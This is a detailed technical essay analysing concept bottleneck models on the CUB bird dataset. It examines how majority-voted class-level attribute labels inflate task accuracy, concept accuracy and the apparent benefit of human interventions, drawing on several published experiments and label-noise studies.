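All six networks started from Inception-v3 with weights learned on ImageNet. The team randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the photographs during training. For each network, they tried several learning rates, schedules for lowering the rate, and strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights). They picked the settings that did best on the validation photographs, then retrained the network on the training and validation photographs together. Since each network was tuned separately, poor tuning probably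 doesn't explain the differences between them.

Joint training has one more setting, the weight λ on the concept loss. Koh and colleagues searched over λ too, and chose the model with the highest task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on the validation photographs. For CUB this gave λ = 0.01. Because the concept loss is a sum over 112 attributes, the average attribute loss has a weight of about 1.1 relative to the species loss.

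The black-box baseline has the same 112-unit layer as the CBMs but no concept loss. Another control drops that layer, to check whether its narrowness reduces accuracy. The last control is a multitask network, which learns the species as its main task and the attributes as a side task. Its species prediction doesn't have to go through the attributes, so people can't correct it by editing them, but the network shows how much the attribute labels help as extra training data.

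| Network | Task error | Gap to black-box baseline | Concept error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box baseline | 17.5% | | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| No 112-unit layer | 17.3% | −0.2 points | |
| Multitask | 16.2% | −1.3 points | |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | +2.4 points | 3.1% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | +6.8 points | 3.4% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | +6.5 points | 3.4% |

### What the bottleneck cost

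The joint CBM misclassifies about 140 more of the 5,794 test photographs than the black-box baseline does, and the other two CBMs each misclassify almost 400 more. Random seeds don't explain these gaps, since two standard deviations across seeds came to 1.2 percentage points or less for every network.

The multitask network is arguably a fairer comparison, because it also learns from the attribute labels. The joint CBM is 3.7 points less accurate than the multitask network, and the other CBMs are about 8 points less accurate. The benefit of the side task is a little surprising, since the species name already determines a photograph's class-level labels. But the labels also encode which species resemble each other, which probably explains the gain.

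Koh and colleagues write in the main text that overall they see no tradeoff between task accuracy and concept accuracy, but in the caption to their plot of the two errors they write that on CUB "there is some trade-off". The caption fits the CUB numbers better. Saying that the bottleneck does not reduce task accuracy on CUB overstates what they found, even for the joint CBM.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee x-rays, where the joint and sequential concept bottleneck models had a root mean square error of 0.418 and the black-box network had 0.441.

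Training on less data didn't help the sequential and independent CBMs on CUB either. They stayed behind the joint CBM and the black-box baseline throughout, and the joint CBM was slightly ahead of the baseline when photographs were scarce. Koh and colleagues did not include a CBM trained on per-image bird labels, so their comparison can't show how much of the joint CBM's 80.1% accuracy depends on the vote.

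### The concept errors

The CBMs get 3.1% to 3.4% of image-attribute pairs wrong. To test whether an ordinary network learns the attributes anyway, Koh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts each attribute from the 112-unit layer of the black-box baseline. The probe gets 9.3% wrong. Its average F1 score, which balances missed attributes against false alarms, is 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the CBMs. They conclude that it helps to train on the concepts from the start rather than trying to extract them from a finished network.

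That conclusion is weaker when the labels are class-level. The black-box baseline correctly identifies the species of 82.5% of the birds, so looking up the attributes of its predicted species would give a concept error of about 3% if confused species differ in 20 attributes. A linear probe can't do that lookup, because picking the most likely species is not a linear operation. The probe's 9.3% error may therefore reflect its own limits more than what the network has learned.

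The joint CBM has the lowest concept error of the three, although joint training lets the concept scores deviate from the labels. This makes sense if the species determines every label, because the species loss then trains the network to predict the concepts too. On the x-rays, the joint CBM has the highest concept error (0.543 against 0.527 and 0.529), but random seeds could explain that difference.

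### Why sequential and independent training fell short

If class-level labels let a model look up the species from a bird's attributes with no loss, a drop of six to seven points in accuracy needs explaining. Koh and colleagues don't investigate the cause on CUB. Training may not find the lookup, and a few other explanations also seem likely.

The concept loss gives every attribute the same weight. To separate two similar sparrows, a network must correctly predict the few attributes on which their codes differ. The loss penalizes a mistake on one of these the same as a wrong value that matches no other likely species. In sequential and independent training, the concept predictor is not trained on the species loss, so its training does not prioritize the attributes that distinguish similar species.

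The concept errors also matter more than their average suggests, because they are probably concentrated in some of the photographs. An error of 3.4% averages 3.8 wrong attributes per photograph. If these CBMs resemble the ones that Havasi and colleagues trained later, which got all 112 attributes right on just under half of the photographs, the remaining photographs have about seven wrong attributes each. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) reports a similar pattern for a concept-based model extracted from a trained network, which got at least four attributes wrong on 25% of test photographs, and finds that CBMs make many such mistakes too. Seven wrong attributes can easily make the predicted code closer to another species' code than to the correct one.

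A linear label predictor can also fail when the concept scores are ideal, meaning that they average the codes of the species that the bird could be. Suppose the picture leaves a 40% chance of species A and a 30% chance each of species B and C. The codes of B and C differ in only 2 positions, while A's code differs from both in 20. The best guess is A. Under the rule that adds 1 for each agreement with a code and subtracts 1 for each disagreement, the scores are

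A: 0.4 × 112 + 0.6 × 72 = 88.0

B: 0.4 × 72 + 0.3 × 112 + 0.3 × 108 = 94.8

so the label predictor chooses B. A trained layer can find better weights, but it can't repair every such case, because 112 averages don't determine 200 separate probabilities.

Sequential training did no better than independent training (24.3% error against 24.0%, which is within the noise). It should have done better, since its label predictor can adapt to the concept predictor's mistakes. I suspect few of those mistakes appear in the label predictor's training data, which consists of concept predictions on photographs the concept predictor has already fitted closely. With class-level labels, these predictions would be nearly identical to the 200 species codes, so the two label predictors would learn from almost the same inputs.

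The shortfall was still present in 2025. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, published that year, reports a task accuracy of 73.0% for a sequential CBM on CUB, slightly below the 2020 figure. A different concept loss raised it to 74.1%, which was not enough to close the gap.

### Correcting concepts on test photographs

Koh and colleagues also simulated a person correcting the model's concepts at test time. They grouped the 112 attributes by name, putting all the wing colours in one group, for example. Each correction filled in a whole group, as if the person had answered "what colour is the wing?" instead of a yes/no question about every colour. They picked the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird.

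For the independent CBM, a correction sets each concept in the group to 0 or 1. The label predictors of the sequential and joint CBMs take logits as input, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For these models, a correction therefore uses the logits that the model gives an attribute across the training photographs. It sets the attribute's logit to the 95th percentile of these values if the attribute is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

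Koh and colleagues call this method ad hoc and suspect that it weakens the corrections. It looks particularly poor for rare attributes. The filter keeps attributes present in as few as ten species, or 5% of the photographs. For such an attribute, the 95th percentile falls at the border between birds with and without it, so correcting the attribute to "present" may set it to a value that is barely positive, or not positive at all.

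Their two descriptions of the visibility rule don't match. According to the main text, they replace a concept only if it is visible in the photograph, which would leave the model's own prediction in place for hidden parts. According to the appendix, they set hidden concepts to 0. The difference matters because Shin and colleagues traced harm to the zeros.

Corrections substantially improved the accuracy of the independent and sequential CBMs, though the gain became large only after several groups had been corrected. They did not help the joint CBM, which comes closest to the black-box baseline. Koh and colleagues then trained a joint CBM whose label predictor takes probabilities instead of logits. Corrections did help this version, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the version that uses logits.

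### What each correction reveals

The "true" values in these experiments are class-level labels, so every correction reveals some of the attributes assigned to the species. If exactly one of the six wing colours, or none, won the vote for each species, wing colour would have seven possible values and provide up to 2.8 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the species. Three such attribute groups would allow 343 combinations, enough in the best case to distinguish all 200 species. Real groups provide less information, because many species share the common colours and the colours of different body parts tend to match.

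Once all 28 groups are filled in, the label predictor has the complete code, which explains the zero error that Shin and colleagues measured. That code is in effect the species name in another format, so the result is weak evidence of how useful a birdwatcher would be.

Koh and colleagues call their own intervention results "nonetheless still optimistic". *Selective Concept Models* (2023), which lets people choose which concepts the model uses, also bases its corrections on CUB on the bird's species and describes this as unrealistic.

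The problem is more obvious when the model chooses the questions. Chauhan and colleagues' policy selects attributes whose scores are uncertain and whose answers would change the species prediction. In their examples, these include the colour under a tail in deep shadow and the shape of closed wings. They present this as a strength because the model can't work out these attributes from the picture, but neither can a person looking at it. She could answer only by recognising the species and remembering what its wings look like, and then she wouldn't need the model.

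Shin and colleagues found that halving the error took 43 corrections when attributes were corrected in random order, but only 12 when the most uncertain ones were corrected first. Class-level labels could explain the difference. When the model is uncertain between two species, the attributes with scores near 0.5 are the ones on which the two species' labels differ, so correcting any one of them points to the right species. The advantage was smaller when correcting whole groups of attributes, which took 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11.

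Saralajew and colleagues raise a related concern, although they don't test interventions. If the score for "curved beak" reflects how the whole bird looks, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence about the species. A person who inspects the beak and corrects the score then supplies a value with a different meaning. The usual benchmark is unlikely to detect this fault because its corrections come from the species code, which is the kind of evidence the label predictor learned to use.

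### Interventions without the vote

Shin and colleagues repeated the intervention experiment on CUB without majority voting. They gave the label predictor a second layer so it could represent more complicated relationships, and searched again for good training settings. Correcting concepts in random order, or starting with the most uncertain, didn't reduce the error. They also tried an unrealistically good order, which starts with the concepts the model gets most wrong. This order helped less than it did with voting, and the error began to rise after about ten corrections.

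A defender of the vote could blame the crowdworkers for this, and they are surely part of the explanation. Without the vote, each "correction" is one untrained worker's answer, which does harm when a careless answer replaces a good prediction.

But the same paper has evidence that the effect can occur without annotation errors. Shin and colleagues generated artificial data in which they flipped each concept value with some probability and then produced the inputs from the flipped values, so every label was correct and the variation within each class was real. More variation still raised the error both before and after the corrections. Artificial data can't show how large this effect is on CUB, but the result suggests that the vote helps by removing real differences between birds as well as mistakes.

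The vote also mislabels birds that differ from the majority of their species, such as the black terns with white underparts. To show how the same bias could affect people, Shin and colleagues describe a model that predicts occupations from photographs, with race among its concepts. If most physicians in the data are white, the vote labels all of them as white, and the model may recognise an Asian man as a physician only when it gets his race wrong. They add that the majority values wouldn't be available for a new photograph in practice, since finding them requires knowing the class.

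### Birds on new backgrounds

The best evidence in the 2020 paper that concept training does more than relabel the species comes from TravelingBirds, a modified version of CUB. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of another place. In the training set, each species has its own type of place, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test set, they shuffled which species went with which type of place, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains. A network that learned to identify robins by the sky will then fail.

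| Network | Task error on CUB | Task error on TravelingBirds | Increase | Concept error on TravelingBirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box baseline | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 points | |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 28.3 points | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 25.3 points | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 24.2 points | 7.2% |

The CBMs went from being worse than the black-box baseline to being 13 to 14.5 points better. Koh and colleagues explain this by the fact that species share attributes. The filter ensures that each attribute is present in at least ten species, so its positive examples appear against at least ten types of background and no single background identifies it. Each species has its own background, which a network that learns the species directly can use as a shortcut.

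This is evidence against the lookup account, because a concept predictor trained on TravelingBirds could have taken the same shortcut, recognising the species from the background and then outputting its code, with no concept error in training. The trained CBMs relied on the background less than such a predictor would, so the concept labels changed which features the networks learned.

The CBMs still lost 24 to 28 points, however, so they used the background a good deal. The joint CBM's four-point lead over the independent one also disappeared, which would make sense if the species loss had added cues that stop working when the background changes. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every set of concepts to make a model more robust. They also give no TravelingBirds result for the multitask network, which would have helped to separate the effect of the attribute labels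 from that of the bottleneck.

TravelingBirds tests only whether a model relies on the bird or on its background. A CBM that recognised a robin by its overall shape and colouring, and then output the robin's attributes, would do well on it without checking any particular body part. The concept errors don't rule this out. The average number of wrong attributes per photograph, divided by the share of misidentified birds, is 16 to 17 for every CBM in the table, on both the original photographs and the new backgrounds. When the species errors doubled, so did the concept errors. A model that recognises whole birds would produce this pattern, but wrong attributes leading to wrong species could also produce it.

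## How well the labels match the photographs and identify the species

In their 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues scored concepts only against class-level labels, so their concept errors don't measure how well those labels describe the photographs. CUB still includes the workers' original answers, so the two sets of labels can be compared without an image model. Saralajew and colleagues did this in their October 2026 preprint. They also trained classifiers on the workers' answers alone, to see how well the attributes identify a species when each photograph keeps its own labels.

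### How often the labels agree

For photograph i and attribute j, let a(i, j) be the worker's answer (1 or 0) and m(i, j) the class-level label of that photograph's species. The worker's certainty code runs from 1 ("could not see") to 4 ("definitely"). For a threshold t, keep only the image-attribute pairs with a code of at least t. Then

agreement(t) = (kept pairs with a(i, j) = m(i, j)) / (all kept pairs).

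At t = 1, which keeps every pair, agreement is about 82%. At t = 4, which keeps only the "definitely" answers, about 55% of the pairs remain and agreement rises to about 84%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and that unsure workers are not its main cause.

Answers marked "definitely" contradict the class-level label 16% of the time. They make up 55% of all answers, so they account for about 9 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement. The remaining answers contradict the label about 20% of the time, so a worker's doubt predicts a mismatch only weakly.

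The certainty code is informative. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that identifies birds by combining computer vision with people's answers to questions, and shows the certainty ratings that five workers gave for the same photographs. The workers were sure about the colour of an ivory gull's crown and eyes and very unsure about its legs. They often guessed about a poor photograph of a whip-poor-will. But a worker can be certain and right and still contradict the class-level label, for example when labelling the striped breast of a female red-winged blackbird.

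### Where the mismatches come from

Some mismatches occur because part of the bird is hidden in the photograph, so a worker can't mark its attributes, but the class-level label still includes them. Saralajew and colleagues found much lower agreement for attributes that are hard to observe, such as those of the tail and fine details of shape, than for overall colour and size.

The majority vote causes other mismatches by overriding correct answers, as with the female blackbirds. When workers split between similar colours and no colour gets a majority, every worker's answer contradicts the class-level labels, although each may have picked a reasonable colour.

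Workers also make mistakes, and one mistake can produce two mismatches with the species code. A worker who marks a buff belly as white adds an attribute the code lacks and omits one it contains.

In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present and the class-level label is "absent". This imbalance grows as the certainty threshold rises. Unless the worker guesses, a hidden part can only cause the opposite disagreement, in which the worker marks an attribute as absent and the class-level label is "present". Hidden parts therefore explain at most about 36% of the mismatches, or 6.5 of the 18 percentage points. Saralajew and colleagues call observability "a primary driver of annotation noise". That fits the differences between attribute groups, but the direction of the disagreements suggests that the vote and the workers' mistakes matter more overall.

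Agreement of 82% also overstates the match, because most labels are zeros. In an average photograph, the worker's labels differ from the species code on about 20 of the 112 attributes. In about 13 of these the worker marked an attribute that the code lacks, and in about 7 she left out one that the code contains. If the code has 20 ones (an illustrative number), the worker marks 13 of them plus 13 other attributes. Half of the attributes she marks are then missing from the code, yet she agrees with it on 82% of the list, because 79 attributes are 0 in both.

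The fact that there are more extra attributes than omissions in this example doesn't show how many of the extra attributes are really there. The 13 extra attributes are 14% of the code's 92 zeros, while the 7 omissions are 35% of its 20 ones. With so many zeros, even a modest rate of false marks would produce many of the extra attributes.

### What a perfect reader of the photographs would score

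A model that reproduced every worker's answer exactly would have a concept accuracy of 82% against class-level labels, which Saralajew and colleagues call an oracle ceiling. The CBM and CEM they trained on class-level labels score about 95%. Part of that score must come from something other than the attributes a worker could report from each photograph, probably knowledge of the species.

Some of the 18 points of disagreement are worker mistakes, which a perfect reader would avoid. But such a reader could reach 95% only if mistakes accounted for at least 13 of the 18 points. Hidden parts could explain 6.5 points, and if they cause more than 5, a perfect reader would fall short of 95% even if every other mismatch were a mistake. Differences between males, females and young birds would lower the score further. So the conclusion of Saralajew and colleagues is probably right, although the true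 ceiling must be higher than 82%.

There is some evidence that it is higher. CBMs and CEMs trained only on the workers' answers agree with the class-level labels on 84% of pairs, slightly more than the workers do, which suggests that learning from many answers averages out some of the noise. A better estimate would need more careful labels for each photograph. A natural next step would be to compare the class-level labels with CUB-S, a relabelling of CUB by Collins and colleagues in which people give a probability to each possible attribute in a group, such as each possible wing colour.

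### Naming the species from the workers' answers

In their second experiment, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the species from workers' answers, without the photographs. Each example consists of one worker's answers for the 112 attributes and the name of the species. A marked attribute becomes +1, an unmarked one becomes −1, and any answer below the certainty threshold becomes 0. The team trained a linear classifier, a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They chose the settings using the answers for the validation photographs and measured accuracy on the answers for the test photographs.

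The best accuracy was 37.5%, from the two-layer network. Random guessing would give 0.5%, so the answers contain a good deal of information about the species, but even the best classifier misidentified more than six birds in ten. At t = 2, which drops only the attributes that workers could not see, the linear classifier reached 32.5%, XGBoost 36.0% and the network 37.5%. The best accuracy was the same when every answer was used. Accuracy fell to 35.5% at t = 3 and to 25.3% at t = 4. The strictest threshold discards almost half of the answers, and the missing information evidently reduces accuracy more than the cleaner labels improve it.

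Saralajew and colleagues exclude class-level labels from this test, because a classifier could name every species by looking up its code.

*Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) also uses class-level labels to train models that classify birds from their attributes. To remove noise, it replaces each answer about an attribute with the median answer for the species, which is the same as a majority vote apart from ties. All photographs of a species then have the same input, so the full dataset of 11,788 photographs has at most 200 distinct inputs. The two smaller datasets have at most 3 distinct inputs for 178 photographs and 10 for 543. This is a reasonable way to find rules that separate species in general, but it can't show whether the attributes visible in one photograph identify the bird in it.

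Shin and colleagues found 0% error when identifying species from the 112 attributes with values taken from the vote. With values from one worker, the attributes identify only about three birds in eight. This drop is surprisingly large, given that the two sets of labels agree 82% of the time.

### What independent errors would do

Suppose the class-level labels were correct and each worker's answer differed from them with a probability of 18%, independently for every attribute. Take two species whose codes differ in 17 attributes, which is about the distance that a lookup model would need to match the error rates of the 2020 joint CBM. A classifier that picks the nearest code looks only at those 17 attributes, since the other 95 favour neither species. It confuses the two species only if at least 9 of the 17 answers are wrong. The chance of this is

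Σ (k = 9 to 17) C(17, k) × 0.18^k × 0.82^(17−k) ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.1%, where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes out of 17.

The table repeats the calculation for codes that are closer together. The third column uses an error rate of 40%. The last column shows how many rivals each species would need at that distance before an error rate of 18% could explain the 62.5% of birds that the best classifier misidentified. This number follows because the total chance of a mistake can't exceed the sum of the chances for each rival species.

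| Attributes that differ | Chance of confusion, 18% errors | Chance of confusion, 40% errors | Rivals needed, 18% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8.6% | 35% | at least 8 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 32% | at least 15 |
| 9 | 1.2% | 27% | about 50 |
| 17 | 0.1% | 20% | over 500 |

Each species can be confused with only 199 others. Even if all of them differed from it in 17 attributes, independent errors would leave accuracy above 76%. So either the codes are much closer together, the errors are not spread evenly, or the classifiers failed to learn some of the information in the answers.

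*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tests the same question with predicted concepts. It adds noise to a random 0% to 50% of the concepts in each test example and averages the accuracy over 100 repetitions. Accuracy falls as the noise increases, but it falls less for a classifier that compares the whole list of concepts with the expected list for each class than for a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum. The paper suggests this is because noise in a heavily weighted concept can dominate the sum. This might also be why the linear classifier was the weakest of the three on the workers' answers, although the errors in those answers are not random.

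### Why the workers' answers do worse than that

The most likely explanation seems to be that errors are concentrated on the attributes that separate similar species. Suppose workers contradict the code 40% of the time on the 17 attributes that distinguish two species and 14% of the time on the other 95. The average over all 112 is still 18%, but the chance of confusing the pair is 20%, compared with 0.1% if the error rate were 18% on every attribute. A few species this easily confused with the correct one would be enough to lower accuracy to 37.5%.

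This pattern is to be expected because workers mark most attributes at similar rates for two species that look alike. The species' codes then differ mainly on attributes where one rate is above 50% and the other is below, and workers disagree most on those attributes.

Errors are also likely to be concentrated in certain photographs. A dark photograph affects many answers at once, and a female that looks unlike the male differs from the species code in several attributes. Some photographs would then have very few mismatches and others perhaps 40, and the birds in those with 40 would be hard to identify even if the average stayed at 20.

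Some codes are probably also very close. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) identifies the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak as the most similar pair of species in CUB and finds that they have the same set of most likely attributes. A birdwatching website distinguishes them by the grosbeak's bigger and heavier beak. The two species' codes can still differ if an attribute gets just over half the votes in one species and just under half in the other, but a single worker's answer about that attribute would hardly help tell the birds apart.

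The classifiers may also have had too few examples, since they trained on only about 24 photographs per species. The linear classifier has more than 22,000 weights, and the two-layer network about 146,000. Saralajew and colleagues argue that the attributes themselves limit accuracy, because all three kinds of classifier gave similar results. But all three trained on the same photographs, so a shortage of examples would lower the accuracy of each of them.

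This shortage wouldn't matter much if errors were independent and rare. Even with an error rate of 18%, a vote among 24 workers would then get a given entry of a species code wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The shortage does matter when two species have similar marking rates. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 24 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a classifier can't reliably tell a species with a rate of 45% from one with 55%.

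Branson and colleagues took these rates seriously from the start. Instead of giving each species a 1 or a 0, they estimated the probability that a worker marks the attribute for a bird of that species:

p(j, s) = (4 p(j) + number of times workers marked j for s) / (4 + number of answers for s),

where p(j) is how often workers mark attribute j across all species. The 4 acts like four extra answers at the average rate, which keeps estimates from small samples away from 0 and 1.

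In the earlier case of "solid breast", marks on 16 of 30 photographs of one species and 14 of 30 of another became a 1 and a 0. If workers mark it on 30% of all photographs, the formula gives probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.45, so a "yes" raises the odds of the first species over the second by a factor of only 1.13. Branson and colleagues note that a table of fixed yes/no attributes loses information and that separate probabilities for each species usually work better when there is enough data.

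### A reference point, not a ceiling

The 37.5% accuracy is a lower bound on what an ideal classifier could achieve with the same answers, because a better method or more photographs could extract more information from them. Reaching 37.5% on 200 equally common species requires the answers to provide at least 1.9 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the species, and they may provide more.

The answers also contain less information than the visible attributes. A worker has to choose between "grey" and "brown", while a concept score of 0.6 can express a colour in between. An image model can also learn from thousands of answers how people usually describe a certain wing, and so avoid one worker's mistake. Both effects would let a model beat 37.5% while looking only at the relevant body parts. Saralajew and colleagues accept this and call the figure the centre of a "reference band" with fuzzy boundaries.

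The photographs contain much more information than the crowdworkers' answers do. In a small experiment by Branson and colleagues, expert birders identified about 93% of CUB birds correctly, and the team attributes the remaining errors to the lack of other clues such as sound, behaviour and location. Careful experts could probably fill in the 112 attributes better than the crowdworkers did. Nobody has measured how accurate a classifier would be with the experts' answers, so it is unclear how far above 37.5% a model could get by using the named attributes alone.

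## Models trained on the original per-image labels

Workers' answers differ between photographs of the same species, so a model trained on them can't get every concept right by recognising the species and reproducing its class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained models on both sets of labels. With the per-image labels, task accuracy fell from 72.6% to 58.2% for a jointly trained CBM and from 76.9% to 67.5% for a CEM.

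### The same models with both sets of labels

Both sets of runs used the same 112 attributes, the same image network (ResNet18, which is smaller than Inception-v3) and the same test photographs. Only the labels changed, so the comparison separates the effect of the vote from that of the filter. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Model | Task accuracy, class-level labels | Task accuracy, per-image labels | Added by the vote |
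| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint CBM | 72.6% | 58.2% | 14.4 points |
| CEM | 76.9% | 67.5% | 9.4 points |
| CBM limited to small patches | 42.8% | 25.2% | 17.6 points |

With majority-voted class-level labels, the joint CBM correctly classifies about 840 more of the 5,794 test photographs than it does with per-image labels, and the CEM about 540 more. The third model computes each concept score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and its task accuracy comes from a linear classifier then fitted to those scores.

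Accuracy also varied more between runs with per-image labels. The standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for the CBM and the CEM, compared with 0.2 with class-level labels. The gaps in accuracy are still much too large to be due to chance.

Some training choices may have widened the gaps. Training stopped when concept accuracy on the validation photographs stopped improving, but per-image labels make that measurement noisy, and species accuracy may peak at a different point in training. The weight on the concept loss, 3 for the CBM and 1 for the CEM, also seems to have been the same for both sets of labels, although a lower weight might suit the noisier per-image labels.

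The treatment of hidden parts could matter too. For the patch model, Saralajew and colleagues weighted each answer in the loss by the worker's certainty, from 0.1 for "could not see" to 1 for "definitely". They describe no such weights for the other two models. If those models treated a hidden leg as a confident "not black", many of their negative labels reflected only that the worker could not see the part.

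The audit has no black-box baseline, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy ResNet18 loses with the bottleneck under either set of labels. The noise studies below don't measure this either, because their tables compare concept-based models only with one another. Koh and colleagues' 82.5% came from a different network and larger images.

A black-box network never uses the attributes, so the missing baseline would be the same with either kind of label. The joint CBM's accuracy is 72.6% with class-level labels and 58.2% with per-image labels, so it would trail the baseline by 14.4 points more with the latter, whatever the baseline is. Even if it came close to the baseline with class-level labels, it would fall well short with per-image labels.

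### Sequential training without the vote

The concept predictors of the joint CBM and the CEM also learn from the species loss. A sequential CBM's concept predictor learns only from the concept labels, so a sequential CBM should depend more on the majority vote that produces the class-level labels.

An informal experiment that has not been peer reviewed suggests that the vote raises accuracy. It used Inception-v3 and 109 attributes, with the filter but not the vote. The sequential CBM identified about 40% of the test birds and the joint CBM about 70%. Koh and colleagues reached 75.7% and 80.1% with class-level labels on the same type of network, so the vote appears to add about 36 points to the accuracy of sequential training and 10 to that of joint training. These differences are rough because the informal experiment also used a more complicated label predictor and a slightly different list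 of attributes.

The sequential figure is close to the 37.5% that the best classifier reached from the workers' answers alone. This would be expected if the concept scores contained little information beyond what workers report, though a single match in an informal experiment could be a coincidence.

When all the predicted concepts were replaced at test time, the joint CBM's accuracy fell to about 15% and the sequential CBM's to about 30%, while the independent CBM reached about 50%. The replacement values were apparently averages of the workers' answers over the training photographs, presumably within each species, and not the answers for the test photograph. The 50% supports this reading, because a label predictor given one worker's answers would be unlikely to score so far above 37.5%.

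The model with the best accuracy before the replacement had the worst accuracy after it. The joint CBM's label predictor had learned to use scores that no longer matched the attributes they were named for, so accurate attribute values helped it little. Shin and colleagues, who also left out the vote, found that correcting concepts in random order didn't reduce the error either, but they substituted the workers' answers for each individual photograph. The informal result is harder to attribute to one worker's carelessness, because averaging removes most individual mistakes.

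### Concept accuracy and AUC

The joint CBM and the CEM get about 95% of concepts right when trained and tested on class-level labels, and about 80% when trained and tested on per-image labels. If the average species code has 20 ones, as in the earlier illustration, workers mark about 26 attributes per photograph. A model that answered "no" to every question would then score 77%, only about 3 points less than the two trained models.

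Saralajew and colleagues also report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which a model can't raise by giving every photograph the same answer. The AUC is the chance that a photograph with an attribute gets a higher score for that attribute than a photograph without it, so guessing gives 50%. Without the vote, the AUC falls from 89.4% to 64.0% for the CBM and from 90.2% to 66.6% for the CEM.

An AUC of 64% to 67% is low, but the workers' answers are hard to predict even for someone who knows the species. A species code with 20 ones includes about half of the attributes that a worker marks and excludes about 92% of those she leaves unmarked. The AUC of a yes/no prediction is the average of these two rates, so using the code as the prediction gives an AUC of about 71%. This figure pools all the attributes, so it is only a rough guide to an average over separate attributes. It suggests that much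 of the fall in AUC comes from the answers used to test the models, and that the models may not be much worse at recognizing the birds' attributes.

Of the three models trained on per-image labels, the patch model has the lowest concept accuracy, at 74.8%, but the highest AUC, at 70.2%. The certainty weights may have helped it, and so may cropping each picture around the bird, which was not used for the other two models. Concept accuracy and AUC can rank the same models in opposite orders when the labels are noisy and mostly zeros.

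### Testing each model on the other labels

Saralajew and colleagues also tested each model on the labels that it had not trained on.

| Model | Class-level training, per-image test | Per-image training, per-image test | Per-image training, class-level test | Class-level training, class-level test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint CBM | 81.1% | 80.0% | 84.1% | 94.6% |
| CEM | 81.2% | 79.8% | 84.1% | 94.9% |
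| Patch model | 80.0% | 74.8% | 77.7% | 90.4% |

The CBM and the CEM trained on per-image labels agree with the class-level labels 84.1% of the time, which is more often than the workers do and more often than the models agree with the kind of labels they trained on. Averaging over many answers can explain this. A network that recognised only the species would ideally score each attribute by the share of that species' photographs labelled as having it. Rounding that share at one half gives the majority vote, so a network can learn the majority vote from per-image labels.

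But 84% is weak evidence that it does. A model that always predicted "no" would agree with 82% of the class-level labels if the average code has 20 ones, or with 90% using Koh and colleagues' count of about one positive for every nine negatives. Saralajew and colleagues conclude from the cross-label scores that the two sets of labels are "substantially consistent", but most of that consistency could come from the zeros. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their main argument that there is a structural mismatch between the two sets.

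The first two columns give a better argument for the vote. Models trained on class-level labels predict the workers' answers on test photographs better than models trained on workers' answers do, by 1.1 points for the CBM, 1.4 for the CEM and 5.2 for the patch model. If the vote mainly destroyed information about individual photographs, it should make these predictions worse, so the noise it removes seems to hurt training at least as much as the lost detail does.

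Models trained on the vote score higher in both cases when compared on the same test labels. Saralajew and colleagues instead take the table as support for per-image training, because the CBM and the CEM score about 3 points higher when trained on per-image labels and tested on class-level labels than the other way round. But those two scores use different test labels, and the class-level labels are easier because they contain more zeros.

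A model could gain this advantage without recognising attributes. The class-level labels match the workers' answers 82% of the time, so a model that identified most species correctly and output the class-level labels for each would also score close to 81%.

### Random errors in class-level labels

The drop in accuracy without the majority vote does not prove that the vote inflates accuracy if label noise alone can cause as large a drop. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun et al., 2025) measured the effect of noise by starting from labels it treated as clean and flipping each concept label for each training photograph with a fixed probability. It then trained CBMs with Inception-v3 and a linear label predictor. The clean labels must be class-level, because replacing every concept with its clean value gave 99.8% accuracy, which the workers' own answers could not have given.

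With independent training, flipping 10% of the labels cut task accuracy from 74.3% to 57.7%, and flipping 30% cut it to 23.3%. The paper reports these drops as 16.6% and 51%, but those figures are percentage points. The relative drops are 22% and 69%. Accuracy fell less with the other two training methods.

| Labels flipped | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
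| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% |

Park and colleagues also flipped species labels. Attribute errors alone harmed the models almost as much as both kinds of error together, so the models are fragile mainly at the concept layer.

Because most labels are zeros, a 10% error rate can make most of the "present" labels wrong. For an attribute present in ten of the 200 species, 4.5% of the photographs have a correct "present" label after the flips and 9.5% have a false one, so about two out of three "present" labels are wrong. At a 20% error rate, about five out of six are wrong.

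Flipped labels also weaken the scores that the independent CBM passes to its label predictor. If a share γ of the labels is flipped, the ideal score for a present attribute falls from 1 to 1 − γ, and the score for an absent one rises from 0 to γ. The difference between them shrinks to 1 − 2γ, which is 0.8 at 10% noise and 0.2 at 40%. The label predictor is less accurate on these scores because it was trained on zeros and ones. Sequential training lets it adapt to the weaker scores, and joint training can also bypass the flipped labels through the species loss.

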